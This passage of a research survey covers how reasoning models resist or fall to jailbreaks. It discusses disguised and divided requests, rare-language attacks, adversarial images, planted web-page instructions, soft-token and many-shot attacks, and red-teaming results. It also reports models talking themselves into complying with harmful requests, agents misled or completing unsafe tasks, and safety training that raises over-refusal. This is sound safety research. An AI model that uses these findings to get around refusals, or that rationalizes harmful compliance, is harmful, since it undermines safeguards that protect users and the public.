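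The policy already covers most disguised requests, since a rule against helping with fraud also applies to fraud in code or in a story. The critics' objection matters more for persuasive justifications, because no policy can list every excuse. An explanation of why a rule exists could lead a model to consider what harm its answer would do if the excuse were false, which a prohibition alone gives it no reason to do.

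## Recovering the request beneath the disguise

A model can apply a rule against fraud only to a request it understands. Some disguises, such as codes, rare languages and altered images, hide the content, so the model has to work out what the words or pictures are before it can judge them. Others, such as stories, assigned roles, claimed professions and requests split into harmless-looking parts, leave every word readable but hide the purpose.

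Reasoning should help more when a prompt hides its content than when it hides the user's purpose. Decoding and translating have right answers, and o1, for example, wrote out an enciphered question in plain English. But a prompt may contain no evidence of the user's real purpose, since an honest nurse and someone pretending to be one can type the same sentence. This may be why persuasion remained the weakest point of the Llama models that Wang, Qin and colleagues trained to reason.

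Being better at reading is not safer in itself. Let $r$ be the chance that a model recovers the request and $c$ the chance that it refuses a request it has recovered. A model that cannot recover the request usually gives a useless answer, so the attack success rate is roughly

$$r\,(1-c)$$

Suppose a model can read half of the messages written in some code and refuses 80% of those it reads, so attacks succeed 10% of the time. If a later model can read every message and still refuses 80%, attacks succeed 20% of the time. Reasoning can raise both $r$ and $c$, and whether attacks succeed more or less often depends on which rises more.

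Released models rarely fail to recognize a harmful request when it is stated plainly. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested this by asking each model to classify the goals in two attack datasets without acting on them. Nearly every model rated all the goals as harmful in nearly every domain, although a refusal to classify also counted as a harmful rating. When a model complies with a disguised request, then, it has usually either failed to work out the plain request or worked it out and not refused.

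### When extra thinking has nothing to work with

OpenAI found that longer thinking protected its models from many text attacks but much less from altered images. To explain the difference, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that inference compute adds robustness only to the extent that the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data.

Recovering a disguised request relies on compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. A child who knows "red cup", "blue cup" and "red ball" will understand "blue ball" the first time they hear it, but will make little sense of "mauve ball" if they don't know the word "mauve". Similarly, a model that has read plenty of French and has learned to refuse requests for poison in English might refuse a French request for poison, even if no training example combined the two.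 The model must already have learned French for this to work.

In one example, an attacker had altered the pixels of a photograph of an American coot, a black water bird. Several vision-language models, which take both images and text, described the picture, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then had to name the subject from each description alone. A model with no training on attacked images described a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" whether it thought briefly or at length. The most robust model described a black bird, possibly a duck. From that description, Claude answered "redshank", another bird, after a little thinking and "American coot" after more.

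The main experiments compare three related vision-language models that differ in their adversarial training, which here means training on altered images. In one test, the picture contained text meant to hijack the model's answer. An attacker with full access to the model also adjusted the pixels, each by at most 16 steps on a scale of 255, to make the model produce an insult. The researchers ran the attack with and without a security instruction to ignore text in the image. They measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is less likely to produce the insult.

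| Model | Adversarial training | Attacker's loss, no instruction | Attacker's loss, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| FARE-LLaVA | Light | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | Extensive | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction helped only the extensively trained model. It seems to have hurt the untrained one, but each figure averages just two runs, and the untrained model's results varied a lot. The instruction had little effect unless the researchers started the model's answer with a suitable description of the picture.

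In a second test, the researchers repeated a defensive instruction up to five times, a crude way to use more computation, and counted the steps an attacker needed. When the attacker could change the pixels a lot, the average rose from 25 steps to 63 for the extensively trained model, but only from 6 to 7 for the untrained one. The lightly trained model improved from 7 steps to 9 under large changes and from 19 to 27 under smaller ones. That fits the hypothesis, because smaller changes leave the picture closer to the model's training data, but the standard errors on the 19 and the 27 are about seven steps each.

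McDonald and colleagues also had models describe 200 altered photographs before classifying them. This raised accuracy by 6.5 percentage points for the untrained model, 9.5 for the lightly trained one and 11 for the extensively trained one. The researchers count only the last two gains as statistically significant, but with 200 pictures, the difference between 6.5 and 9.5 points is weak evidence that light training increased the benefit. Model size did not make up for the missing training. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, gained half a point on altered images and five points on clean ones.

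The test closest to deliberative alignment used InternVL 3.5, a vision model trained to reason at length. Thousands of extra reasoning tokens protected it significantly only after the researchers adversarially trained its image encoder. Shown an altered picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the retrained model mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning. The original model mentioned it four times, concluded that the snout was absent and answered wrongly.

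### From altered images to text

The point also applies to text. A model reasons from its interpretation of the input, so if it misreads a question in a language it barely knows, it can reason at length about the wrong question. The hypothesis also gives developers some hope, because a model that already knew each language and each type of harm would not need safety examples for every combination of the two.

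Other features of the experiments do not carry over to disguised requests. The attacker used the model's weights to find pixel changes that stop it from recognizing the picture, whereas most disguised requests consist of words the model can read. An attacker who alters an image wants the model to misread it, but someone who asks for malware in a rare language needs the model to understand the request. Most of the tests measured classification or resistance to planted text and included no harmful request for the model to refuse.

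The hypothesis also explains little about hidden purposes. A role-play prompt can get a harmful answer even when it consists of ordinary sentences that appear in many forms in the model's training data. So familiar parts may be necessary for reasoning to help, but they are not enough.

### Understanding a language without refusing in it

Languages are a good test of the hypothesis because models know some far better than others. Yang, Liu and colleagues (*LASA*, 2026) used six standard methods to give two chat models safety training in only English, Chinese and Korean, then tested them in ten languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate in Thai fell from 17% to between 0% and 3%, depending on the method, so refusals transferred to a language without safety examples. In Swahili it fell from 46% to between 19% and 38%. Qwen2.5 7B improved less in Swahili, going from 56% to between 44%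 and 57%.

Yang and colleagues think that models learn meanings that are shared across languages but learn to refuse in particular languages. They therefore looked for the layer of the model where prompts group by meaning more than by language. The silhouette score $S$ measures how much closer items lie to their own group than to other groups. The layer they want is the one where the score for grouping by meaning exceeds the score for grouping by language by the most:

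$$L_s = \arg\max_{l}\,\big[S_{\text{meaning}}(l) - S_{\text{language}}(l)\big]$$

This is a middle layer, between early layers that process the words of a particular language and late layers that prepare an answer in one. The researchers trained a small classifier on the middle layer to detect harmful prompts, then trained the model to answer with the classifier's output as an extra input. They still used only the same three languages, but attack success in Swahili fell to 13% in Qwen2.5 7B and 8% in Llama. Across the Qwen2.5 models, the classifier did better in Swahili when the model showed more general knowledge in that language, as McDonald and colleagues' hypothesis predicts. The usefulness tests covered knowledge, conversation and mathematics, so they would probably not reveal extra refusals of harmless requests.

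Refusal works similarly across many languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 languages and computed refusal directions like those of Nguyen and colleagues, but for individual languages. When they removed the English direction from a model's activations, the model stopped refusing most harmful requests in the other languages too. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well.

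The shared mechanism did not make the models equally safe in every language. Even unmodified, three of them complied with 57% to 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba. Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to models representing harmful and harmless prompts too similarly in languages other than English, but their measurements only partly support this. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two kinds of prompt were further apart in Yoruba (a silhouette score of 0.32) than in German (0.22), yet the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

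Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, have an explanation that fits these numbers better. They tested three chat models in 23 languages, sorted by how much of the web is written in each. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the most common languages and 43.9% in the rarest. But a harmfulness score derived from the common languages still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones in the rare languages, usually with at least 85% accuracy on random pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. The scores were lower in the rare languages, so many harmful prompts fell short of the level at which the model refuses. When the researchers artificially strengthened the harmfulness signal, the models often refused again. Using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from a language to adjust the threshold, they achieved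 a 54.5-point gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, compared with 33.6 points for the better of two existing methods.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late*, a 2026 study of the reasoning model Sarvam-30B, describes a similar split. At every layer, the model's internal direction for detecting harm was nearly perpendicular to its direction for refusing. A model can therefore register harm strongly without moving toward a refusal.

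Models may struggle to recognize harmful requests in the rarest languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the refusal-direction experiments on Qwen2.5 14B with three more languages. The model complied with 25% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction nearly eliminated compliance in Belarusian but left it above 40% in the other two. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik had no reliable effect, even on their own language, and the model's activations poorly separated harmful from harmless prompts in these languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) likewise found that harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili usually produced less than 10% of the refusal signal they produced in English.

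Writing out its reasoning could help a model that detects the harm in a request but doesn't refuse, because stating the harm gives the model a second chance to respond to it. It could help much less when the request is in Tajik and the model barely understands the language.

### Copying the refusals without the reasoning

Developers often train small models on a stronger model's answers, and reasoning models are an attractive source because they are good at refusing harmful requests. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected o1-mini's answers to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They fine-tuned three small chat models on these answers, which included no reasoning, and tested them on a separate set of prompts, also in ten languages.

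| Model | Attack success before | After training on all answers | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

All three models did worse after training on the full set, although Llama's change was within chance variation. A likelier cause than copied mistakes is o1-mini's borderline answers, since o1-mini itself failed on only 3.1% of the test prompts. A judge model classed about a third of its answers as borderline, for example because they discussed a sensitive piece of history or worked through a role play without giving dangerous help. o1-mini may have reasoned its way to each of these, but the training data included only the harmful-looking prompt and the cooperative reply. When the researchers removed the borderline answers, Llama and Qwen became safer than they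 had been before training.

The result shows that a reasoning model's answers can teach the wrong lesson when the reasoning is left out. It doesn't show that including the reasoning would have fixed this, because the researchers had no version of the data with o1-mini's reasoning. All three student models also got worse at math, with or without the borderline answers, so the training may have damaged them more generally.

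*Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* (Al Sahili, 2026), a small project, offers some evidence from training with the reasoning included. Al Sahili fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on STAR-1, the set of 1,000 policy-based examples, and tested it in English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi. Training on the English data raised the average share of safe responses on StrongREJECT from 37% to 66%. The share reached 81% with translated prompts and 83% with translated prompts and reasoning. English-language reasoning about policy therefore transferred in part, and translating the prompts helped more than also translating the reasoning. An automated judge scored the answers, and the study did not measure over-refusal.

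Translating a role play out of English can make it less effective. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), two small chat models refused WildJailbreak's elaborate prompts more often in several languages than in English, by as much as 41 percentage points in Bengali. The answers they did give were also less harmful outside English. The paper attributes this to the models following long role-play instructions less well in those languages, though a length limit that cut off more of the non-English answers may have contributed. In the formula above, this is a fall in $r$, and a more capable model would lose that protection.

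### Purposes the model has to infer

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognize hidden purposes. They split 100 harmful requests into parts, none of which stated the whole aim. The user's final question was neutral. As a control, they put the original request into the prompt in one piece. They tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and counted an attack as successful only if the answer fully served the harmful aim.

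With no other text in the prompt, the models never complied with the intact requests but complied with 40% to 48% of the divided ones, depending on how the parts fit together. When the researchers scattered the parts through a long document, compliance rose to between 55% and 60%, compared with 5% for intact requests. Without the long document, GPT-5.2 complied with 8% to 24% of the divided requests, while Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with more than 90%.

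The failures don't happen because the model has trouble putting the parts together. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with deliberative alignment, reconstructed harmless aims from similar parts at least 95% of the time. In the hardest long-document version, it reconstructed every harmless aim but still complied with 60% of the harmful requests.

Fu and colleagues then sorted gpt-oss-20b's reasoning traces by what went wrong. In some, the model pieced together the request without identifying it as harmful, while in others it identified the danger but answered anyway.

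| Reasoning effort | Safe | Harm not recognized | Danger noted, answered anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

More reasoning effort mainly reduced failures to recognize the danger. As a result, the share of failures in which the model had noted the danger rose from about a fifth at low effort to more than two fifths at high effort. *RAPO* (2026) suggests that models fail on complex requests because the reasoning trace grows long but only a small part of it concerns safety.

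Training on safety reasoning made a 7B reasoning model refuse more of the divided requests, but also many more harmless ones. The model complied with 66% of the divided requests before such training, 45% after STAR-1 and 18% after another method, SafePath. Both methods brought compliance with intact requests to zero. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 1.6% to 36% with STAR-1 and 41% with SafePath, so some of the gain may come from refusing anything that looks suspicious.

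Reasoning models can also identify a harmful purpose and then justify complying, even when the request is undisguised. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) tested open models that developers had trained further in mathematics or code. Under a fairly low threshold for harm, the original chat models complied with fewer than 5% of plainly harmful requests, while the reasoning versions complied with 60% to 95%. In 20% to 60% of the cases where they complied, depending on the model, the reasoning trace contained an excuse the user had never offered. For example, when asked how to steal customers' card details, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing defenses.

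In more than 85% of these traces, the model had correctly stated that the request was harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked the models whether the requests were safe, they labeled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. Adding as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to one model's training raised its refusal rate above 95%. So few examples probably couldn't teach a model what harm is, so they more likely taught it to act on what it already recognized. These models were not trained with deliberative alignment, so their failure rates are little evidence about models that were.

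*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes a related pattern inside poorly aligned reasoning models. The score from a probe for refusal stayed about as high as in safer models during most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer.

Some safety training now directly teaches models to recover the request beneath a disguise. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025), a teacher model is given a disguised request and its plain version, and writes a short explanation of how the first leads to the second. A student model learns to write such an explanation before it answers. The student is also trained on harmless requests, so that it doesn't learn to find a harmful purpose in every request. This method suits disguises whose plain version is already known, but a request that cites the user's profession may have no plainer version, because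 the claim may be true.

When the purpose of a request is uncertain, a model can give a cautious answer and let the user explain. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests this with questions that sound harmful but have a verified harmless purpose. The models kept their position when users merely pushed back, and became more helpful when users clarified what they wanted. This is the right behavior toward an honest user, but a dishonest user can write the same clarification, and the model receives only the text.

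## Whether longer thinking makes refusals more robust

gpt-oss-20b responded safely to far more of Fu and colleagues' divided harmful requests when it used more reasoning effort. If longer thinking always helped this much, developers could make a model harder to trick without predicting how the next harmful request will be disguised. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in January 2025 on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini.

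### How OpenAI varied the attack and the thinking

The researchers requested several levels of reasoning effort and recorded how much inference compute the models spent. They did not train the models against the attacks, and in the text experiments they added no special defensive prompt. They also varied how hard the attacker tried, so they could plot attack success against both inference compute and attacker effort.

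The attacker's effort took a different form in each attack. A many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of the model doing what the attacker wants, so the researchers varied the prompt's length. An automated attacker, itself a reasoning model, had up to 25 attempts and learned from its failures. The researchers also varied the number of instructions planted in web pages. Finally, they used the models' weights to optimize soft tokens, which are lists of numbers fed to a model in place of words. Ordinary users can't do this, but it shows how well the models resist an unusually powerful attacker.

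| Task | What the attacker wanted | Rule | How the researchers graded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems next to text the model should ignore | The answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer | Clear | Comparison with the attacker's number |
| Questions about a web page with planted instructions | A particular code word | Clear | A model that always agreed with human graders |
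| OpenAI's internal rule-following test | A breach of one rule | Clear | Whether the answer broke the rule |
| Harmful requests from StrongREJECT | Forbidden help | Often unclear | A model that compared the answer with the original request |
| Altered images | A wrong label | Clear | Comparison with the right label |

The researchers gave most tasks clear rules so they could test the effect of longer thinking separately from disputes about what a policy means. But even human graders often struggled to agree on whether an answer to one of the harmful requests broke the policy.

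### Attacks on clear rules

In the math tasks, the researchers told the model to ignore everything between two markers, where the attacker could write anything. At any given attack length, the attack's success rate tended toward zero as the model thought for longer. In one trace, a model considered following 22 examples that all gave the answer 42, then noticed that they were inside the section it had to ignore and did the multiplication.

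Planted instructions on web pages also stopped working in most settings once the model thought for long enough. Attacks using soft tokens were harder to resist. More thinking reduced their success on nearly every task, but attacks with enough soft tokens still worked well at the levels of compute tested.

These results were unusual. Making models larger had done little for their robustness. Training against known attacks often makes a model worse at ordinary tasks, whereas longer thinking tends to improve its performance on them as well.

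However, the rules in the math tasks were simple, and the model could read them in the prompt. The researchers also tested policies that the models had to recall from training, combining 60 requests that OpenAI's policies forbid with 35 known jailbreaks. The models' goodness@0.1, their average safety against the most effective tenth of the jailbreaks, rose almost steadily as they thought longer. Longer thinking therefore also helped with harmful requests disguised using a fixed list of jailbreaks.

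### Judges, laws and loopholes

The benefit disappeared when the automated attacker could reword harmful requests freely. At every level of thinking, it succeeded within a few attempts. Early on, it usually tried removing any sign of bad intent, for example by turning a request for help with hiding dangerous plans into a general question about privacy tools. OpenAI's policies may allow an answer to the general question, but the grader compared that answer with the original request and could count it as a success for the attacker.

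Requests reworded in the past tense caused similar problems. Many-shot attacks using them succeeded up to 25% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the original wording, and more thinking did not seem to help. After reading the answers, the researchers were unsure whether some of them broke any rule. In one case, the grader had counted a general account of how people used to plagiarize as help with wrongdoing.

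Zaremba and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the model to a judge and the policy to the law. A judge with more time makes fewer mistakes applying the law. But if the law permits something harmful, a careful judge will permit it too, and somebody has to change the law.

A simple formula shows why thinking cannot close a loophole. Let $g$ be the share of reworded requests that the policy allows the model to answer but the grader still counts as successful attacks. Let $e(c)$ be the chance that the model wrongly answers one of the other requests after an amount of thinking $c$. The measured attack success rate is then

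$$A(c) = g + (1-g)\,e(c)$$

If $g$ is 30% and more thinking reduces $e(c)$ from 20% to 1%, the attack success rate falls from 44% to about 31%. Further thinking cannot bring it below 30%.

The remaining 30% may include harmless answers that the grader wrongly counted as successful attacks, and harmful answers that the policy allows, in which case the policy needs rewriting. Zaremba and colleagues mostly blame a mismatch between the grader and the policy. They give examples but no count, so their explanation is plausible but unproven.

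OpenAI's test with human attackers is more informative because expert judges assessed the answers against the company's own policies. Forty people tried to make o1-preview break its rules on erotic content, illicit behavior, extremism and self-harm, without knowing how much thinking the model was doing. They found 20 successful prompts at each of five levels of thinking, and the researchers then tested each level on the 80 prompts found at the other four.

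| Measure | Level 1 (least thinking) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts before a success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts from the other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Longer thinking slowed people down but didn't stop them: they needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. Each level was also tested with prompts that had worked at the other levels, but those success rates are harder to interpret. The prompts used at the lowest level had all worked against a model thinking for longer, and those used at the highest had all worked against one thinking for less. This difference alone could make the highest level look more robust.

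### When more thinking helps the attacker

In some math tasks, attack success first rose and then fell as the model thought longer. This was clearest when the attacker told the model to give seven times the right answer. With very little thinking, the model could not carry out the instruction, so it appeared safe. With somewhat more, it could solve the problem and multiply by seven, and with more still, it recognized that it should ignore the instruction. The chance that an attack succeeds is $r(1-c)$, where $r$ is the chance that the model can do what the attacker wants and $c$ is the chance that it then declines. Longer thinking raised $r$ first and $c$ later.

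The results on altered images are less clear than those on text. A version of o1 with image input classified altered pictures more accurately when it thought for longer, but it also improved on unaltered pictures. The pixel changes were designed to attack Google's Bard, so changes designed for o1 might have caused more errors. McDonald and colleagues note that longer thinking helps less when attackers use images or have access to a model's internals, but they argue that it can still help if the altered input resembles the training data closely enough.

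Attackers can also interfere with a model's thinking. OpenAI's testers found a way to make a model reason less, which worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. A developer could at least watch for unusually short reasoning traces.

At every requested level except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most thinking than in typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues suspect that the model had become stuck in unproductive loops. *Concise-9B* (2026) describes a similar pattern in ordinary problem-solving, where larger thinking budgets raised average accuracy even though longer traces were less often correct, partly because hard problems take longer.

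Some attacks use long reasoning to hide a harmful request, and Fortune (2025) reported success rates above 80% in some tests. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI had only made models think for longer, but they see teaching models to use that time wisely as a promising way to make them more robust.

### Open models and visible traces

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, ran similar tests on 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model a budget of between 100 and 16,000 reasoning tokens. They cut off the model's reasoning and asked for an answer if it reached the limit, and prompted it to continue if it stopped early. This controls the length of thinking more directly than asking for more effort.

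Longer thinking helped when the prompt contained an explicit instruction to protect. Alibaba's QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the instructions planted in its input when it thought for 100 tokens, and about 75% when it thought for 16,000. The rate at which it kept a secret in its prompt rose from around 60% to 80%.

The budget made almost no difference on harmful requests. Qwen3 8B, for example, refused about 70% of them whether it had 100 tokens or 16,000. Wu and colleagues suggest that such requests are too ambiguous for extra reasoning to help much, which agrees with OpenAI's explanation. Another possible reason is that the other tests stated the rule in the prompt, while here the models had only their safety training to rely on. Deliberative alignment is meant to supply that rule.

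These results assume that the attacker sees only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues graded the reasoning traces instead, longer thinking made the models less safe. If each token has at least a small chance $p$ of revealing something harmful, whatever came before it, the chance that a trace of $L$ tokens reveals something is at least

$$1-(1-p)^L$$

If $p$ is one in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000 tokens. In the experiments, the safety of the traces on harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% as the budget grew.

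How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. If dangerous instructions or a secret appear in a visible trace, the attacker has them even if the model then refuses. But if a model mentions a planted instruction in its trace and then ignores it, the attacker has usually gained nothing.

Models that use tools while they think may take a harmful action before they reach an answer, so hiding the trace does not remove the problem for them. Wu and colleagues simulated this with a model from Microsoft's Phi-4 family. Its resistance to unsafe tool calls fell from 100% to about 87% as its thinking budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens.

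### Effort settings on newer models

Several studies from 2026 ran newer models at different effort settings. Fu and colleagues gave their divided requests to gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. *Safety Paradox* (2026) tried one jailbreak on models from several companies. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) studied shopping agents on websites that steer buyers toward certain products. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) studied agents that control a robot arm.

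The table gives failure rates, so lower is better. A failure means complying with a harmful request, buying a product other than the best one for the user, or reaching an unsafe outcome with the arm.

| Test | Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided harmful requests, no other text | gpt-oss-120b | 28% | 9% | 8% |
| Divided harmful requests in a long document | gpt-oss-120b | 88% | 60% | 37% |
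| One jailbreak | gpt-oss-20b | 91.2% | 6.9% | 0.2% |
| The same jailbreak | GPT-5 | 33.7% | about 51.5% | about 51.5% |
| Shopping on websites that steer buyers | GPT-5.5 | 88.3% | 50.0% | 51.7% |
| Shopping on websites that steer buyers | GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.3% | – | 10.0% |
| Robot arm | GPT-6 Astra | 72.2% | 75.0% | 94.3% |

Higher reasoning effort made the two gpt-oss models much more resistant. *Safety Paradox* attributes this to deliberative alignment, because at high effort the models wrote out safety rules that were not in the prompt. But it describes GPT-5 as having the same kind of training, and GPT-5 resisted best at low effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied with about 95% of the requests at every setting, but it wrote only about 120 tokens of reasoning each time, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of longer thinking.

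Longer thinking can do little to improve robustness when attacks almost never work. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's tests of browser agents, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards on succeeded in 0.5% of attempts with thinking and in none without it.

GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that controlled the robot arm, did not refuse at any setting, even when the user openly asked for something harmful. At low effort, it sometimes tried a task and failed. More thinking made it more competent, so it completed more of the unsafe tasks. In the formula above, $c$ was zero and only $r$ changed. The benchmark has just 36 tasks, about eight of which involve an openly malicious user, and some of the harms are mild, such as writing profanity on a whiteboard.

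Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models*, found a related effect when they compressed reasoning models to save computation. Any apparent gain in resistance to jailbreaks came largely from failed attempts to give a harmful answer. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that a model is less capable, whether from compression or a low effort setting.

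### Separating policy reasoning from general accuracy

Longer thinking makes models better at most tasks, so a fall in attack success may reflect a general gain in accuracy and have little to do with reasoning about rules. Zaremba and colleagues mention the danger of "safetywashing", or presenting improvements in capability as improvements in safety. They reply that models with more pretraining had been less robust on similar tests. This suggests that results on their tests don't simply reflect capability, but it doesn't show what the extra thinking contributes.

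A matched control can help. Li, Epperson and colleagues gave their agents the same requests and products with the website's steering switched on and off. Let $R_0(c)$ be the share of best purchases without steering at effort $c$, and $R(c)$ the share with it. The damage done by the steering is

$$\Delta(c) = R_0(c) - R(c)$$

Greater robustness shrinks $\Delta$, the success rate without steering minus the rate with it. At low effort, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best product every time without steering and 51.7% of the time with it, so $\Delta$ was 48.3 percentage points. At high effort, it chose the best product 90% of the time with steering, so $\Delta$ was at most 10 points. A general gain in accuracy would raise both rates, but it can't explain this improvement because the model had already reached 100% without steering.

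Even high effort failed when the best product was hard to find. In a catalog of 2,112 products, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best one in 90% of unsteered cases and in none of the 50 steered ones. In all 50, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results, so thinking harder about the products it saw could not reveal a better one on a later page.

For refusals, the matching control is to test a harmless request in the same disguise at each effort setting. Fu and colleagues' results give similar evidence, though indirectly. At low effort, gpt-oss-120b fully carried out 88% of the harmful requests that were split into pieces within long documents, so it could already put most of them together. Better reading comprehension alone would therefore not explain why it responded differently at higher effort.

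A developer would also need to measure over-refusal at each setting, because a model that just became more cautious the longer it thought would look more robust too. Zaremba and colleagues did not measure this. Researchers could test specifically for reasoning about policy by keeping the thinking budget fixed and changing the rule. If the model applies its policy, it should start answering a request once the policy permits it.

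*RAPO* found that, on one set of disguised requests, safety took up 27.9% of the reasoning when the model refused and 15.7% when the attack succeeded. The content of the reasoning may therefore matter more than its length. But a model that is going to refuse has more reason to write about safety. Ri and colleagues also found that the choice between refusing and complying is already strongly encoded at the beginning of the reasoning trace, so much of the later reasoning may have little influence on it.

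## Whether the reasoning decides the answer

Teaching a model to reason about policy can help only if the reasoning affects what the model does. A reasoning trace might look careful even if the model was already set to refuse or comply before writing it. In June 2026, Ri and colleagues at Princeton University tested whether this happens in four open reasoning models: Qwen3 8B, Olmo 3 7B Think, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment.

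The study used 2,500 harmful prompts, including 2,000 elaborately disguised requests from WildJailbreak and 500 prompts from Fortress. It also used 2,885 harmless prompts that looked dangerous. Four classifiers voted on whether each final answer, excluding the reasoning trace, was a refusal.

### Predicting the outcome from the first token

Ri and colleagues trained a probe on the model's internal representation of the first token in the trace to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. At that point the model has read the whole prompt but written almost none of its reasoning.

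They scored the probe by its AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Despite the name, it has a simple meaning. Pick at random one prompt $R$ that the model ends up refusing and one prompt $C$ that it ends up answering, and let $s$ be the probe's score for how likely a refusal is. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(R) > s(C)\big)$$

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. At 0.9, the probe ranks the two prompts correctly nine times out of ten. Across the four models, the probes scored between 0.84 and 0.95. When the researchers set a cutoff to turn the scores into yes-or-no predictions, the probes were right 76% to 88% of the time, with refusals and compliances weighted equally.

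A probe given only the first word performed at or near chance for three of the models and reached only 0.60 for gpt-oss-20b. Probes on the prompt predicted the outcome poorly until just before the prompt ended, when their accuracy rose sharply.

Ri and colleagues also measured how far apart the two groups lay at each position $t$ in the trace:

$$J(t) = \frac{\lVert \mu_R(t) - \mu_C(t) \rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\,\Sigma_W(t)}$$

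Here $\mu_R$ and $\mu_C$ are the average representations for traces that end in refusal and compliance, and the denominator is the total variation within the groups. $J$ started high, fell through the middle of the trace and rose again at the end. Five more models, including Qwen3 32B, had the same pattern. Traces on different subjects have little in common halfway through, and this extra variation lowers $J$ even if each model's leaning stays the same, so the dip does not necessarily mean that the models became undecided.

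### Cutting traces short and switching thinking off

The researchers then checked how early in the trace the outcome stops varying. For each prompt they generated eight traces and cut each one off after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its length. From every cut they sampled eight final answers. If $q$ is the share of these that are refusals, the variation is

$$4q(1-q)$$

This measure is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. With six refusals and two compliances, $q$ is 0.75 and the measure is $4 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.75$. Eight tosses of a fair coin would give 0.875 on average rather than 1, because small samples often split unevenly by chance.

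After 20% of the trace, the average was below 0.2 for every model, and it kept falling. If all prompts were alike, 0.2 would mean that about 95% of the answers agreed. But the same average could come from many prompts on which all the answers agree and a few on which they are still split, and deliberation would matter most on those few. Agreement among the eight answers also doesn't show that they match the answer the model would give after a full trace.

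Comparing answers with and without thinking avoids that second problem. Ri and colleagues generated 32 answers to each prompt with thinking on and 32 with it off, and took the majority verdict of each set. The two verdicts matched for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. In Qwen3 8B, at least, there were many mistakes for thinking to correct, since the model complied with 87% of the harmful prompts.

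When thinking changed the verdict, it didn't improve both error rates for any model. Qwen3, Olmo and Phi-4 tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while gpt-oss-20b tended to refuse more of both. The results were much the same when the researchers counted even small shifts in the refusal rate, not only changes in the majority verdict, though Phi-4 was a mild exception. Forcing the models to keep thinking after they would have stopped made little difference.

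Higher reasoning effort made gpt-oss-20b much safer on Fu and colleagues' divided requests. Ri and colleagues found that the model's over-refusal rate tended to rise with its thinking budget, so part of that gain may have come from the model becoming more cautious in general. However, the two studies used different prompts, and a divided request takes more reasoning to understand than most requests in WildJailbreak.

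### Changes of stance within a trace

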